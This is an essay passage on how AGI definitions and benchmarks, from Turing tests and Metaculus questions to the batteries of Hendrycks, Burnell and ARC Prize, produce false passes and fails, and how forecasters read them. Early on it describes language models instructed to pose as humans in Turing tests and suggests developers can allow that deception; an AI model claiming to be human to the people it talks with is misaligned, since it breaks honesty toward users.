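A model can also fail a Turing test because its developer has forbidden it to claim to be human. Jones and Bergen (2025) found in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that in 19% of games, judges asked directly whether they were talking to a human, and a model under such a ban would give itself away each time. A judge could also try to identify a commercial chatbot by asking how to make a chemical weapon, since its refusal may not sound like a person's. Either failure would show how the developer wants the model to behave, but very little about its competence.

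Jones and Bergen's experiment shows how much a model's instructions matter. In 1,023 games of up to five minutes, judges exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, then chose which was the person. The researchers told every language model to convince the judge that it was human. They also told some versions of GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B to adopt the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and writes very short replies.

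| Model | Chosen as the human, with persona | Chosen as the human, without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 did better than the people it competed with, whom judges chose as the human only 27% of the time. Without it, the same model usually lost. Someone who tested GPT-4.5 only without the persona might have concluded that it couldn't hold a human-like conversation, when it only needed different instructions. Both models posed as people rather than refusing, so a developer can avoid a false fail caused by refusal by allowing the deception.

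The weak definition requires a system to be "able" to pass, which might cover a model that could pass if its developer lifted a ban. But someone would still have to demonstrate the system or vouch for it, and a company that doesn't want to advertise a system for deceiving people might do neither.

Limits on practice and input are harder to dismiss as minor details. A system that needed 101 hours of practice to explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* would fail by about an hour. That failure matters if we care about learning speed, as Chollet does, but not if we care only about performance, as Dhar and colleagues do.

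The weak definition's exam comes as images, so a text-only system might fail it even if it could solve every problem as typed text. A blind mathematician would also fail if given images, but an examination board would give her the exam in braille, and we wouldn't doubt her general intelligence. A system that can't see, however, can't do some kinds of work, so its failure is a false negative only if the competence we care about doesn't require sight.

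### A test that only seagulls pass

Other false fails happen because a test measures something peculiar to people. *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) illustrates this with a story about two philosophers trying to define flight on a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. They can't define it as moving through the air, because a thrown pebble does that, or as staying aloft, because clouds and balloons do. Having wings and feathers isn't enough either, because penguins have both.

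They settle instead on a test in which one radar screen tracks a real seagull and another tracks the supposed flying machine. The machine passes if the philosophers can never tell which is which, whatever experiments they try. The test correctly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but it also excludes helicopters, jet aircraft, bats and hummingbirds. French concludes that it detects only flight like a Nordic seagull's, and that the Turing test likewise detects only intelligence like a human's.

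He argues that a judge can identify any machine that hasn't lived a human life by asking questions that draw on unconscious associations, such as how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal or how suitable dry leaves are as a hiding place. The judge first asks a sample of people fifty to a hundred of these questions. She then asks both candidates the same questions and concludes that the one whose ratings are closer to the sample's average is the human.

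French argues that banning such questions wouldn't help, because any good question about analogies or categories depends on the same associations. A being exactly like us except for having eyes on its knees would experience bicycles, long trousers and crowded corridors differently. Its answers would give it away, even though the position of its eyes has nothing to do with its intelligence.

In *Peeking behind the screen*, a later paper, French calls the original Turing test "too hard and too anthropocentric" and sees no need for a stronger version. The strong Metaculus definition still includes one, a two-hour test that uses text, images and audio.

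French's claim about what machines can't do has held up less well than his point about seagulls. Turney (2001) replied in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* that a computer without a body could answer French's questions by using statistical information. People have written a great deal about leaves, hiding places and breakfast cereals, so a machine might learn many of our associations from text. GPT-4.5 has no body, so its success gives Turney some support. But the median game in that experiment had only eight messages, too few for French's fifty questions.

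Capable systems do fail actual Turing tests for being unlike people. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won a Loebner bronze medal in 2018, observed that a contestant would seem less human if it knew the exact population of Norway, while answering "no idea" would be more human but neither intelligent nor useful. Jones and Bergen likewise found that judges who chose a witness as the human because it lacked some piece of knowledge were among the most accurate, and the persona that worked so well included not knowing much about the world.

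The weakest systems in the same experiment got practically the same result, despite very different abilities. Judges chose GPT-4o, which had no persona, as the human 21% of the time. They chose ELIZA, Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program from the 1960s, 23% of the time, partly because some of them didn't expect an AI to be so rude. GPT-4o can write programs and explain chemistry, while ELIZA does little more than rearrange what the user types.

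Intelligent people are more likely to fail an imitation test when they have to imitate a more specific person. Wellyanto and colleagues had contestants impersonate someone the judge knew. In ten rounds, friends of one of the researchers competed against a language model to pass as him, and the judges preferred the model in seven. Ten rounds are too few to show that the model was better, but the friends' losses don't suggest that they lacked general intelligence.

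French's philosophers can reply to the inventor of the helicopter that they wanted a *sufficient* condition for flight, so that they could be certain about whatever passed, and they accept that failing the test proves nothing. French agrees that a machine that passed the Turing test would be intelligent, but he objects that hardly anything could pass, which makes the test useless for studying intelligence in general.

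The reply is sound, but it limits what we can learn from a forecast. If passing a battery is sufficient for generality but not necessary, the first general system will arrive no later than the first pass, and perhaps years earlier. An even chance of a pass by 2030 would then mean at least an even chance of a general system by 2030. This reasoning fails if narrow systems can also pass, as they did with the Atari games and SuperGLUE. The first general system could then arrive before or after the first pass.

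French's philosophers can also watch their radar screens for as long as they like, which makes their test very hard to pass by mistake. A five-minute conversation with an untrained judge is easier to pass by mistake, yet a system can still fail it for being unlike people.

### Forecasting the wording or the idea

Anyone forecasting when a system will pass must decide how seriously to take these obstacles. A forecaster who reads the question literally might expect a long delay because nobody is organising a Loebner-style contest. Another might ignore the details and predict when AI will seem generally intelligent.

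Both approaches appear in the comments on Manifold's market about "weak AGI" by the end of 2025. The market cites the Metaculus date, but its creator decided to settle it on whether he and most industry experts thought weak AGI had arrived. One trader bet against weak AGI because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the single-system requirement, and so was betting on the Metaculus wording. The creator expected AI to reach weak AGI but bet against it because he doubted that experts would recognise it. The two were forecasting different events, but their bets went into the same price, which stood at 29%.

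A similar disagreement followed the 2023 post on the Loebner Prize. Forecasts on Metaculus then implied a 25% chance that a system would meet the weak definition by July 2024. The post's author, thinking about the contest, found this hard to imagine because a judge could easily expose the chatbots of the time. A commenter, thinking about a general leap in ability, suggested imagining instead that AI had fully automated AI software research by that date, because the ability to win the medal would soon follow.

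The movement of the Metaculus forecast is harder to interpret. The table gives the community's median date for each question.

| Date of reading | Weak definition | Strong definition |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | May 2027 | — |
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | — |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
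| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

An undated copy of Anthony's weak question shows a median of 12 November 2027. It lists 1,516 forecasters, fewer than the 1,663 in July 2025, so it is probably older than anything in the table. The median therefore seems to have moved earlier by about seven months, then later by sixteen, then earlier by almost a year.

The date moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, even though AI models improved a great deal over that period. One explanation is that the earliest predicted dates passed. In July 2025, forecasters on Anthony's question put a quarter of their probability on dates before 28 December 2025. When that day came and the question was still open, they had to move that quarter to later dates.

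If forecasters had learned only that the first 25% of the probability had expired, the new median would have been the date that originally had 62.5% of the probability before it (the expired 25% plus half of the remaining 75%). That date lies between the old median of May 2027 and the old upper quartile of May 2030, probably in the middle or second half of 2028. The actual median in summer 2026 was about the same. By then more than 25% of the original probability had expired, which by itself would have moved the median later still, so better models may have kept it from moving further.

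General pessimism about AI fits the figures less well, because between October 2025 and July 2026 the strong median moved about eight months earlier while the weak one moved ten months later. The passage of time explains this difference too. In October 2025 the lower quartile for the strong definition was October 2028, so very little of its probability could have expired in nine months.

Forecasters might also have started to take the weak question's wording more seriously. Models could improve at almost everything while nobody ran the conversation test or trained a model on fewer than ten SAT exams. A forecaster who noticed this would have moved their date for the weak question later without losing confidence in AI. The medians are not enough to distinguish this explanation from the passage of time, because both would mainly affect the weak question.

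After July 2026, the forecast dates for both questions moved earlier, which suggests that forecasters were responding to progress in AI. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with results over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all underestimated progress, especially in mathematics. Forecasters who realised this would have had a good reason to bring both dates forward. But better mathematics doesn't remove SAT papers from a model's training data, so a forecaster who followed the wording strictly would have had less reason to change the weak date.

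On 26 October 2026, Metaculus showed a lower quartile of 23 September 2026 for the weak definition, so a quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed, even though the question was still open. A past date could still be correct, because the original rules set the resolution date as the day someone publicly describes a qualifying system, even if judges accept it later. Some of that probability may come from old forecasts that people never updated. The rest would come from forecasters who think an already announced system will count. The median combines their forecasts with those of people still waiting for somebody to run the tests.

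## Batteries redesigned to be better evidence

People who design tests know about most of these faults, and since 2025 several groups have proposed replacements for the short list. The groups disagree about its main fault. Some think four tests cover too little. Others worry that developers can see the questions, or that too few people have taken the tests to compare their results with those of AI systems. A few object to having a fixed list.

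### Ten abilities from a theory of human intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. It bases that range on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, which arranges mental abilities in a hierarchy. General intelligence is at the top, followed by broad abilities such as visual processing, and then many narrow abilities such as finding a path through a maze. Psychologists worked out these groups over about a century using factor analysis, which, like principal component analysis, looks for a few dimensions behind many correlated scores. Almost all major intelligence tests given to one person at a time now reflect the theory.

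Basing the battery on a theory of human cognition gives it a better claim to broad coverage than a forecaster's own choice of four benchmarks would have. Hendrycks and colleagues call the theory the most empirically validated model of human cognition, although one of them, the psychologist Kevin McGrew, helped develop it. They also cite published challenges to it by Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom.

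Applying the theory to machines raises a separate problem, because factor analysis identifies abilities from differences between people. If every adult recognised familiar faces equally well, face recognition wouldn't correlate with anything, and factor analysis wouldn't identify it as an ability, even though a machine might lack it. Two abilities that are distinct in people might also be one in a machine, or the reverse.

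Each broad ability is worth ten points. The table gives an example task for each, with the scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Broad ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem about dice | 4 | 10 |
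| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a story read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
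| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4 across seven of the abilities and none in the other three. Each model scored three points for speed, all from reading, writing and simple arithmetic, and none from the other seven speed tests. A list of examinations and programming tests would have shown most of the progress but missed the gap in memory. The scores are more useful as a worked example than as a guide to current systems, because in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models.

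### What the total leaves out

In this scheme, a score of 100% means AGI. Because an average reaches 100% only if every part does, a system must get full marks on all 47 abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues score separately. A system with a 99% chance of full marks on each ability would meet that standard only 62% of the time if its failures were independent.

Many educated people would also score below 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a perfect score describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, not a typical graduate. A deaf historian would lose most of the points for auditory processing. Three of the points for visual processing depend on generating images and short videos, which few adults could do well on request.

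Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a high average could hide a disabling gap. A system that scored 90% overall but nothing on long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and would have to relearn its user's business at every meeting. They compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts, but an ordinary average lets high scores make up for a low one. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would fit the comparison better. It would give this system 0% instead of 90%. If the system scored one point out of ten for storage, its geometric mean would be 79%, compared with an ordinary average of 91%.

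Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are also a choice. Leaving out speed would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 60%, while making storage worth 30 points and sharing the other 70 equally would lower it to 44%. They therefore recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total. The ten scores are better evidence about a system than the total alone, but a forecaster still can't tell from them whether a question has resolved.

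### Workarounds that look like breadth

Hendrycks and colleagues warn about "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. Their main example is the context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. A user can paste in the whole record of a project, and the model will seem to remember it. But processing all that text takes a lot of computation, and the method fails when the work takes weeks and the record keeps growing. In another example, a model that can't reliably recall facts looks them up, but a search won't find what the model and its user decided last month unless someone stored it.

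Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead measure memory by how well a system keeps track of information over time, regardless of how it does so, because human long-term and short-term memory may have no counterpart in a machine. They would count a system that keeps excellent notes as having a good memory.

The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. If pasting in the record fails after several weeks, a test of that length will reveal the failure without anyone looking inside the system. If the notes still work after a year, it's hard to see what competence the system lacks. The workaround is misleading mainly when the test is short, and most tests are short because long ones are expensive.

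### Describing tasks instead of fixing the questions

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks in their battery, such as recalling the gist of a film, and give a few examples instead of a fixed set of questions. Evaluators can then use the best tests available at the time. Some descriptions include existing datasets, but Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a good score on one as necessary and not sufficient. To guard against contamination, they advise evaluators to rephrase questions or write similar new ones.

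Defining a test by task descriptions improves its validity, because a description covers a whole region of the task distribution, while a dataset contains only a few points from it. Developers can't memorize the answers to questions that evaluators haven't written yet. They can still practise the same kind of question, but that gets harder as the descriptions get broader.

The drawback is that somebody has to judge how well a system did. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to publish their own estimates of a system's score and leave readers to decide which are reasonable. A three-point disagreement hardly matters for a system at 57%, but near 95%, the threshold in the prediction market that uses this definition, it would determine who gets paid.

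The definition's scope also limits what a high score would imply. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills, so a system doesn't fail because it can't build a model car. They aim to describe the mind of one educated adult, not the combined expertise of an economy. They also don't offer the score as a direct predictor of automation, so a forecaster who wants to know when AI will replace most workers would need a different measure.

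### A profile measured against people

Burnell and colleagues think that earlier proposals, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, cover too little of human cognition and lack sound comparisons with people. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they propose ten abilities, but the two lists only partly overlap. Eight of theirs are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition means knowing about and monitoring one's own thinking, and executive functions include planning and resisting a habitual response. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic eight.

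Burnell and colleagues leave speed off this list and would measure it separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Hendrycks and colleagues give it a tenth of the total score, the same weight as mathematics. The two expert groups disagree on this even though they have similar aims and published five months apart. Burnell and colleagues call their list a starting point and think some parts of human cognition probably won't matter in machines.

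One proposal sets five conditions for the tasks in a battery. Each task should isolate a particular ability. Evaluators should keep the test questions private, and an independent third party should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should range from easy to very hard for people, and each ability should have tasks in several formats.

A large sample of people would take the same tests as the system, with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues suggest sampling adults with at least a secondary education who represent the population in age, sex and so on. For each ability, evaluators would then report the percentage of people the system outperforms, along with the uncertainty, since a model can give very different answers when asked the same question twice.

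This comparison would remove much of the guesswork from calling a system "human-level". Burnell and colleagues write that a system below the human median on even one ability has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real tasks. But by the earlier calculation for ten correlated tests, about 91% of people would also be below the median on at least one, so the profile is fair to machines only if we don't expect their abilities to be more even than ours.

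Burnell and colleagues argue that even a system in the 99th percentile on all ten abilities would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures everything people can do. They also accept that researchers still have to show how each ability relates to performance in real work. Their proposal therefore provides more information but no clear verdict. The framework doesn't set a pass mark, so a forecaster who wanted one, such as "above the median on all ten", would have to choose it.

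### What has been built since

Burnell and colleagues found few good tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition. In March 2026, Google DeepMind and Kaggle opened a contest to create some. The prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the best two entries on each ability and four grand prizes of $25,000.

GAUGE won a grand prize, according to *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from the winners' employer, Eros Innovation. GAUGE tests metacognition by checking whether a model declines to answer when it is unsure. A model can report low confidence and then act as if it were certain, so a confidence rating alone would miss this fault. The researchers tested eight models with questions about mathematics, logic and facts.

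A prize for executive functions went to Turn Bench, a set of simple games. zxsimon describes one of them in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. The player either gathers resources directly or spends several turns building a farm to produce them, and the goal changes partway through. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Haiku spent five days building a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake but kept building.

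That looks like a failure to change plans, which the game is meant to detect. But only five people tried the games for comparison, whereas the framework requires a large representative sample, and anyone, including developers, can play them online. zxsimon admits that nothing yet links good play to good performance at work, and also wonders whether the models performed as well as they could, since small changes to a prompt can affect a model's performance. Prizes for separate tests also don't yet provide a profile, which requires giving all the tests to the same systems and to comparable samples of people.

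In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a test of 544 simple questions, such as what colours certain letters are in a photograph of a neon sign (Google, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 432 of them are private. The questions come in 136 families of four similar items, and the main scoring rule requires a model to get all four right across repeated attempts.

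| Measure, for the five best models | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct on a single attempt | 96% to 98% |
| Correct on at least one of four tries | 100% |
| Correct every time, across a family | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.6% |

Part of the drop from the first row to the last is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. People also make careless mistakes, so the 85.6% is hard to interpret without a human score under the same rule. Google, which develops the Gemini models, can still see the questions withheld from the public. The independent verification that Burnell and colleagues demand matters most in a case like this.

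### Looking for tasks that people find easy

Google also asked the public for everyday questions that current models get wrong, so that the test can change as models improve. ARC Prize uses this idea to define AGI. Its president, Greg Kamradt, told Scientific American in July 2025 that we will have AGI when we can no longer come up with problems that people can do and AI can't.

Kamradt contrasts this with tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, which set problems beyond most people with doctorates. According to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), the exam's designers tried every question on leading models and removed any that a model answered correctly. OpenAI's o1, the best of the early models, scored 8%. Because the designers had kept only questions that the models failed, that low score showed little about how able o1 was, and a person who failed the same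 questions would still be generally intelligent. A machine's failure on problems that ordinary people solve easily is much better evidence of a gap in its abilities.

How easy a problem must be for people isn't obvious, though. ARC Prize gave its second set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, to 400 people. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concludes from the results that people without training can solve every puzzle in the set. But Kamradt told Scientific American that the average score was 66%, and that solving every puzzle took the combined answers of five to ten people. If a puzzle counts as easy whenever someone in a small group can solve it, a machine as able as any one member of the group would still fail to solve them all.

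The definition protects well against training for the test, since developers can't practise on a task that nobody has invented. It is also the strictest conjunctive rule, because a system fails on a single exception even if it does everything else better than people. French's objection to the Turing test also applies, since a critic could always find another question that is easy only for someone who has lived a human life. Somebody would have to rule out tasks that test for being human and, for a system without a body, physical tasks such as tying a shoelace.

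Hendrycks and colleagues complain that AGI acts as a constantly moving goalpost. ARC Prize accepts that the goalpost moves and asks when it will stop. Under ARC Prize's definition, one good example that anyone can check is enough to prove that AGI hasn't arrived, but nobody can prove that it has, because another example might turn up later. When Kamradt gave the interview, no AI had finished a single level of the games that ARC Prize was building for ARC-AGI-3. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of them in one harness, and ARC Prize still didn't call it AGI.

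A forecaster could make the criterion usable by setting a time limit on the search. For example, the question might resolve positively if a public contest with a large prize ran for a year and nobody submitted a qualifying task. The forecaster would also need to define "can't". The five best models on Humanity's First Exam each passed all of it if one success in four tries is enough, but none did if every try must succeed.

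### Two hours with expert judges

Matthew Barnett, who wrote the strong Metaculus question, later replaced its four tests with a single one, calling the old definition out of date and the new one clearer and more thorough. A system now has to pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, with a conversation of at least two hours. The judges and human contestants must all have an expert's understanding of current AI and how it fails. The judges try hard to expose the machine, and the contestants try hard to show that they are human.

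Barnett in effect kept the two-hour adversarial Turing test from the strong list, required expert participants and dropped the other tests. The conversation can still cover most of what the other written tests measured, because a judge with two hours can ask about law, set a programming problem or invent a game and teach the rules, all with questions that no developer has seen. Experts also know which questions to ask. Dropping the model car task removes an obstacle that had little to do with thinking.

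Barnett's pass mark also avoids a fault in the Loebner contest, where a perfect imitation of a person had only a 69% chance of winning silver. His rule is that at least half the judges must rate the machine as more human than at least a fifth of the people. With five human contestants, the machine only has to avoid last place with at least half the judges. Each judge would rank a machine indistinguishable from a person last one time in six, so with ten independent judges it would pass 99.8% of the time.

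The lenient pass mark lets a machine pass by luck, and the question resolves as soon as *any* system passes one properly run test. If judges correctly ranked a machine last 70% of the time, it would still have about a 15% chance of passing with ten judges, and ten such trials would give about an 80% chance of at least one pass. Limiting the number of attempts, or requiring a second pass with new judges, would easily fix this.

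Other weaknesses of the test are harder to fix. Like any Turing test, it rewards systems for seeming human. Two hours is also too short to show whether a system can run a project for a month or remember what it learned last week, and GPT-5 scored zero on that kind of memory. Someone must also recruit a group of experts to hold a trial, and Metaculus's administrators must then decide whether the trial was well designed.

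### Whether a bad definition is worse than none

Some people would rather have no measure than a poor one. In 2025, a sceptic of short AI timelines argued that if we measured happiness by counting how often a person smiles each day, we would understand happiness less well than before, because we would have replaced a vague but sound idea with a precise but wrong one. Similarly, AlphaGo's rating at go rose steeply in the years before 2017, and anyone who had used that rating to measure general intelligence would have concluded that AGI was close.

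A count of smiles misleads people when they forget what it stands for. A date for passing four tests can mislead them in the same way, since journalists will call it the date of AGI. The more official the test looks, the fewer readers will ask whether it measures the right thing.

Doing without a definition also causes problems. The same sceptic predicted that there would be no AGI on 1 January 2030. Unless people agree beforehand on what would count, nobody will be able to tell whether the prediction came true, and both sides are likely to claim they were right. Burnell and colleagues blame the lack of clear measures for AI being both overhyped and underestimated, and they think it makes good policy harder to write. The sceptic also suggested watching whether AI increases its users' profits by displacing human labour, which is itself an operationalization.

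It is possible to keep the checkable question without pretending that it is the concept. A forecaster can predict when a system will pass the tests and then estimate separately how likely such a system is to be general. For a given date:

P(general system exists) = P(pass) × P(general system exists, given a pass) + P(no pass) × P(general system exists, given no pass)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that some system will pass the tests by 2030. She thinks there is a 25% chance that a general system will exist by then if some system passes, and a 10% chance if none does. Her probability of a general system by 2030 is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 19%. Anyone can check the 60% against events, at least over many such forecasts. The 25% and the 10% are her judgements about false passes and false fails, and a reader who disagrees with them can substitute other numbers and still use her 60%.
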